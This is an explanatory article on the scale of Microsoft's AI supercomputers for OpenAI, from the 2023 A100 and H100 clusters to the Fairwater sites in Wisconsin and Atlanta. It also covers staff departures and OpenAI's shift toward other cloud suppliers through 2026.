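The orca must be the A100 machine, and Eagle was probably part of the whale. Data Center Dynamics guessed that the orca was Eagle, but TOP500 lists Eagle's installation year as 2023, which is too late for the orca.

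Scott's animal comparison is too imprecise to show how large the machines were. Data Center Dynamics notes that a blue whale is more than twice as long as an orca and about 25 times as heavy. Nvidia rated the A100 at 312 teraflops for 16-bit arithmetic and the H100 at 989. If the orca was SemiAnalysis's cluster of 25,000 A100s, a machine with twice its computing power would need about 16,000 H100s, and one with 25 times its power would need about 200,000. Scott did say which machine trained which model and in what order Microsoft built the machines.

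### How big was the whole machine?

The leaders never gave the total number of GPUs in the machine they were building for OpenAI. Microsoft also left the power figure blank in Eagle's TOP500 entry, which doesn't list a city. When Fortune asked about Omdia's estimate, a spokesperson praised Microsoft's chip suppliers but gave no number. Scott had called press speculation about a $100 billion supercomputer "amusingly wrong" without giving the correct figure.

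The best outside evidence concerns Microsoft's large AI data center in Goodyear, Arizona. In *Microsoft's AI Strategy Deconstructed*, Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Xie (2025) describe it as OpenAI's second major training cluster, after Iowa. They say Microsoft completed the first H100 building there in 2023 and added H200s in a separate building in 2024.

Epoch AI's *Microsoft Goodyear* (2026) estimates the computing capacity of each building from satellite images, cooling equipment and company disclosures. It puts the first building at the equivalent of 29,000 H100s, and the whole site at 58,000 once the second building was operating in January 2025. If that is right, Patel and Nishball were too optimistic in 2023, when they expected more than 75,000 GPUs at one Arizona site by mid-2024.

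Nobody has shown that Eagle was in Goodyear, but the date and type of GPU are consistent with it. If it was there, its 14,400 GPUs were about half of those in the first building and a quarter of those at the site in January 2025, which matches "a fraction of the ultimate scale". The whale would then have had around 29,000 H100s when Scott described it, and nearly four times the computing power of the orca.

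## Fairwater, departures and OpenAI's other suppliers (2025 to December 2026)

Microsoft's next design, Fairwater, was several times larger than anything at Goodyear. Guthrie previewed it in a keynote at Build in May 2025, and Microsoft announced it by name that September. The first site is in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, and the second is near Atlanta. Guthrie wrote in Microsoft's *Inside the world's most powerful AI datacenter* that the Wisconsin site would have hundreds of thousands of Nvidia GPUs on "a single flat networking", meaning that a message between any two GPUs passes through very few switches.

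He didn't give an exact number, but it is possible to estimate one. In Microsoft's *Infinite scale*, the November 2025 post that introduced the Atlanta site, Guthrie put a rack at up to 72 GPUs and about 140 kilowatts. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* estimates that the computing equipment in the first Wisconsin building can draw 369 megawatts:

369,000 kW ÷ 140 kW × 72 GPUs ≈ 190,000 GPUs

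Storage and other equipment use some of that power, so the true number is probably a little lower. "Hundreds of thousands" is therefore high for the building that has opened. The phrase fits Atlanta better, where the same calculation gives about 330,000 GPUs from the 636 megawatts in Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta*.

### How the buildings work

In 2023 Chappell preferred InfiniBand to NVLink, Nvidia's faster short-range connection, because InfiniBand let programmers treat all GPUs alike. At Fairwater, Microsoft uses NVLink within each rack. A GPU can exchange 1.8 terabytes a second with the others in its rack, 18 times what it can send to the rest of the building, so it matters again which GPUs share a rack.

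Between racks, Guthrie described a two-tier Ethernet network running on Microsoft's own switch software. He said this avoided dependence on one supplier and let Microsoft use commodity hardware. The earlier arithmetic for a two-layer tree of 64-port switches gave a limit of 2,048 GPUs. Engineers can raise it by splitting each 800-gigabit port into eight 100-gigabit ports and giving every GPU a connection to eight parallel networks. Each switch then has 512 ports:

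512 bottom switches × 256 GPUs each = 131,072 GPUs

That is still short of 190,000. Either some of the links are shared, so the GPUs can't all send at full speed at once, or Microsoft uses an arrangement it hasn't described.

The building has two stories so that engineers can place racks above and below each other as well as side by side, which puts more GPUs within reach of short cables. Liquid cooling also lets them pack the racks tightly. Cold liquid runs through the servers, carries the heat outside and comes back, whereas the older A100 sites relied on evaporating water. Guthrie said that filling the Atlanta system once takes as much water as 20 homes use in a year.

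Microsoft smooths out the power swings of large training jobs with on-site energy storage, limits on the GPUs' power use, and software that gives idle GPUs extra work. In Atlanta, it left out backup generators and batteries for the GPUs because the local grid is reliable. Guthrie put its availability at 99.99%, or about 53 minutes of outage a year. A training job can resume from a checkpoint after an outage, so it needs backup power less than a bank's website does.

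### One job across two states

Microsoft has linked the sites with dedicated fiber-optic cable so that they can train one model together. Russinovich says in Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* that the largest training jobs now need several data centers, and the article adds that land and power are easier to find when the sites are far apart.

Mount Pleasant and Atlanta are about 1,100 kilometers apart. Light in a glass fiber takes at least 5.5 milliseconds to travel that far, compared with half a microsecond for a 100-meter cable. That delay rules out splitting work that needs constant exchanges between the sites, but the all-reduce step can tolerate it. If each site first averages its own GPUs' corrections, only one set has to travel. For a model with a trillion parameters at two bytes each, that set is 16 terabits, which 20 links of 800 gigabits per second could carry in one second.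 Guthrie doesn't give the capacity of the real connection in either of his posts.

Alistair Speirs, by then a general manager for Azure infrastructure, described Fairwater in November 2025 as "a network of sites supporting that one job". The two Fairwater sites couldn't yet have worked that way, because Wisconsin didn't start up until April 2026. Microsoft could have been linking Atlanta to its older supercomputers, but it hasn't named a model that it or OpenAI trained this way.

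Russinovich also said that "nobody's really run into that problem yet" because nobody else had reached Microsoft's scale. Two months earlier, *xAI's Colossus 2* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou, 2025) had called Google the "master of multi-datacenter-training".

Microsoft's claim that the linked sites could train models with "hundreds of trillions of parameters" needs a qualification as well. Take a model with 100 trillion parameters and the same ratio of text to parameters as GPT-3. Training it would take about 10²⁹ operations. Epoch AI's estimates for the two sites add up to 2.4 × 10²¹ operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic. At 30% efficiency:

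10²⁹ ÷ (0.3 × 2.4 × 10²¹) ≈ 140 million seconds, or about four and a half years

The claim makes more sense for models that use only a fraction of their parameters on each word. If they used a twentieth, training would take less than three months.

### Ten times the fastest supercomputer?

Guthrie wrote that the Wisconsin site "will deliver 10X the performance of the world’s fastest supercomputer today". Nadella made the same claim on the day of the announcement, according to *Nadella Announces ‘Most Powerful AI Data Center’ in Wisconsin* (Fabbro, 2025). Neither named the supercomputer used for comparison, the performance measure or the numerical precision, and whether the claim is true depends on all three.

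The fastest machine on the TOP500 at the time was El Capitan, at a US government laboratory. *Colossus versus El Capitan* gives its theoretical peak as 2.746 exaflops (billion billion operations per second) in double precision, which the TOP500's Linpack benchmark uses. Nvidia rates a GB200 GPU at about 40 teraflops in double precision, less than the older H100, because AI doesn't need that precision. So 190,000 of them would peak at about 7.6 exaflops, under three times El Capitan's figure.

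Training and running AI models can use much lower precision. AMD, which made El Capitan's chips, rates them 32 times faster in 8-bit arithmetic than in double precision. At that rate, the whole machine would reach about 88 exaflops. Epoch AI's figure for the first Wisconsin building is 882 exaflops, ten times as much.

| Comparison | Other machine | First Wisconsin building | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
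| El Capitan, double precision | 2.7 exaflops | 7.6 exaflops | 2.8 |
| El Capitan, 8-bit | 88 exaflops | 882 exaflops | 10 |
| Colossus 1, in H100 equivalents | about 275,000 | 446,000 | 1.6 |

The last row uses xAI's Colossus 1 in Memphis, which Eliahou Ontiveros and his co-authors considered the largest single AI cluster in operation that September. They estimated that it had roughly 200,000 H100s and H200s plus 30,000 GB200s.

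Microsoft was therefore probably comparing its new machine's peak low-precision performance with that of a scientific supercomputer, not another AI cluster. If so, the claim is sound. But heise's *Microsoft unveils the "world's most powerful data center"* took it to mean ten times the computing power of the best-equipped data center, and the claim is false in that sense. It can't be checked against a benchmark score because Microsoft gave none in Guthrie's posts or when it announced the site's completion.

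### When Wisconsin opened

Atlanta was the second site Microsoft announced but the first to start, in October 2025. Nadella posted on 16 April 2026 that Wisconsin was "going live, ahead of schedule" (reproduced in longportapp.cn, 2026). Microsoft (2026) started up equipment there in April and announced on 23 June that construction was complete and the facility was "now fully operational".

Whether the site was "ahead of schedule" depends on which schedule is used. Microsoft wrote in *Made in Wisconsin* in September 2025 that it expected to finish construction and bring the site online in "early 2026". The same post mentions an investment of $3.3 billion, which can't have covered the chips because it comes to only about $17,000 per GPU, including the building. Epoch AI's estimate of $14 billion for everything comes to about $74,000 per GPU.

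Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, said in June that Wisconsin was now home to "the world’s most powerful supercomputer", but Epoch AI estimates that Microsoft's Atlanta site was more powerful. Atlanta had reached the equivalent of 769,000 H100s nine days earlier, against 446,000 in Wisconsin. In November, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* ranked Anthropic and Amazon's site at New Carlisle first with 1,037 megawatts, nearly three times Wisconsin's 369. Epoch AI expects about 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so estimation error is unlikely to explain that gap.

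The Wisconsin site leads Epoch AI's list of planned sites, at 2,263 megawatts in 2028. That forecast may be too early, because it has the second building running by February 2027, and Microsoft said in June that it would finish that building in 2028. *Microsoft Shrinks Data Center Count, Grows Footprint In Mount Pleasant* (Casey, 2026) reports that village planners in October backed a revised plan with fewer buildings but more floor space.

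### The GB300 cluster

The same month that Atlanta opened, Microsoft announced a separate cluster for OpenAI with 4,608 GB300 GPUs in 64 racks, about 1% of the current estimate for Atlanta. It used Nvidia's InfiniBand instead of Fairwater's Ethernet. Nvidia described it as "purpose-built for OpenAI’s most demanding AI inference workloads", although the announcement also mentioned training.

The cluster was notable for its generation of chip. In the announcement, Chappell called it the industry's first large GB300 cluster in production and said it would let customers like OpenAI deploy new infrastructure "at unprecedented scale and speed". She had left Microsoft within two months.

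### Chappell at Nscale

On 4 December 2025 Nscale, a British company that builds data centers and rents out GPUs, announced Chappell as its president of AI infrastructure, running engineering and operations worldwide from Seattle. Nscale credited her with leading the design and operation of "four generations of supercomputers powering ChatGPT" (Nscale, 2025). Nscale didn't name her successor at Microsoft.

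She had moved from Microsoft to one of its suppliers, Nscale, which already had a deal to deploy about 200,000 GB300 GPUs for Microsoft across Europe. The Information reported that by March 2026 Nscale had also signed a letter of intent to provide Microsoft with 1.35 gigawatts of computing capacity. That would run nearly 700,000 GPUs at Fairwater's power per rack, but a letter of intent is weaker than a contract.

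Chappell has spoken about scale much as she did at Azure, but now about whole sites. In strategy+business' *How neocloud Nscale is navigating the AI infrastructure boom*, she said customers wanted sites of hundreds of megawatts built "in 12 months, not three years". She said racks had quickly gone from 6 kilowatts to more than 130, which made air cooling impractical for new designs. Nscale responded by building from prefabricated modules and simulating each site before construction.

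She told The Information, "We have the experience and the recipe to scale." The plan was for a site in West Virginia with 2 gigawatts of computing by mid-2028 and about 8 by 2031, powered by roughly 1,000 gas generators. The Information put the cost of one gigawatt of Nvidia servers at more than $50 billion, so the full plan would cost more than $400 billion. Nscale expected revenue of $1.5 billion in 2026, and The Information called it the riskiest company in AI.

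In October 2026 Microsoft pulled out of a much smaller project at Loughton, northeast of London. It and Nscale had announced the project in September 2025 as what they said would be the UK's largest supercomputer, and planned to install 23,040 GPUs there in early 2027. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft Withdraws From Nscale’s Planned Essex AI Data Center* (2026), the withdrawal left the site without its only publicly announced customer, and Microsoft declined to comment.

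The most likely reason is electricity, since Nscale had learned that the Loughton site wouldn't have enough until the 2030s. Chappell had named a different main worry for the industry in keeping up with demand, telling strategy+business that "the big one is talent" and that people already talked a lot about energy. She can hardly be blamed for the choice of site, because the companies announced it before she joined.

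Microsoft withdrew from Nscale's Loughton data centre while Nscale was preparing to raise $3 billion on the stock market, according to *Microsoft reportedly quits Nscale’s UK data centre before IPO* (Dina, 2026). Nscale says it remains committed to Loughton, according to *Microsoft pulls out of Nscale's £2bn Loughton AI data centre* (Ingham, 2026). The withdrawal doesn't appear to have ended Nscale's other work for Microsoft.

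### Boyd, Guthrie and Russinovich

Eric Boyd, who used lessons from OpenAI's clusters to build a product for other customers, left Microsoft in 2026 after nearly 17 years. He now leads the infrastructure team at Anthropic, an OpenAI rival, according to Windows Report's *Anthropic Hires Microsoft Azure AI Veteran, Eric Boyd, to Lead Infrastructure Team*.

Guthrie and Russinovich were still at Microsoft when it opened its Atlanta datacenter. In November 2025 Guthrie was executive vice president of Cloud + AI, as he had been in 2023. Russinovich was still Azure's chief technology officer and also a deputy chief information security officer.

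Guthrie and Russinovich had both begun to talk less about the number of GPUs and more about connecting them. Guthrie said that leading in AI "isn’t just about adding more GPUs" but about making them work as one system. Russinovich said that training the newest models required "not just one datacenter, not two, but multiples of that".

### OpenAI's other suppliers

Under the 2019 deal, Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud supplier. In January 2025 Microsoft gave up exclusivity on new capacity but kept a right of first refusal, so OpenAI had to offer it the business before going elsewhere. That May, Microsoft (2025) still described ChatGPT as "built entirely on Azure products and services".

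Under new terms agreed in October 2025, OpenAI committed to buying another $250 billion of Azure services, and Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal. OpenAI was by then signing large contracts with Microsoft's competitors. The Wall Street Journal had reported one with Oracle worth $300 billion over about five years. In November OpenAI announced a $38 billion, seven-year contract with Amazon, the company Kevin Scott had feared losing OpenAI to in 2018. The two companies added $100 billion to it in February 2026. The Oracle and Amazon contracts total $438 billion, compared with the $250 billion committed to Azure.

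The companies have since loosened the terms again, and by July 2026 Microsoft had given up its exclusive access to OpenAI's models and products, according to Malik's *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset* (2026). The $250 billion commitment still stood in late October, when 24matins' *OpenAI rapporte 10 milliards de dollars à Microsoft en seulement trois mois* (2026) described the relationship as less exclusive but financially close.

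The data centers show the same change. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, which it runs with Oracle, had the equivalent of 1,019,000 H100s in July 2026, according to Epoch AI, more than either Fairwater site. The two Fairwater sites together have about 1,215,000, but OpenAI probably shares them with Microsoft's AI teams.

Microsoft's income from OpenAI has grown even as it has lost its exclusive rights. Microsoft booked $24.1 billion from OpenAI in the year to June 2026, according to its annual filing (Prior, 2026, *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI*). In the following quarter it took in $10 billion from OpenAI, about 11% of its total revenue (Bishop, 2026, *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*). That is about $109 million a day, more than the $60 million of Azure services it offered OpenAI in 2016 to cover three years. Both totals include OpenAI's revenue-share payments as well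 as its spending on computing. Even if all the money counted toward the $250 billion OpenAI has promised to spend, meeting that commitment would take more than six years at the latest rate.
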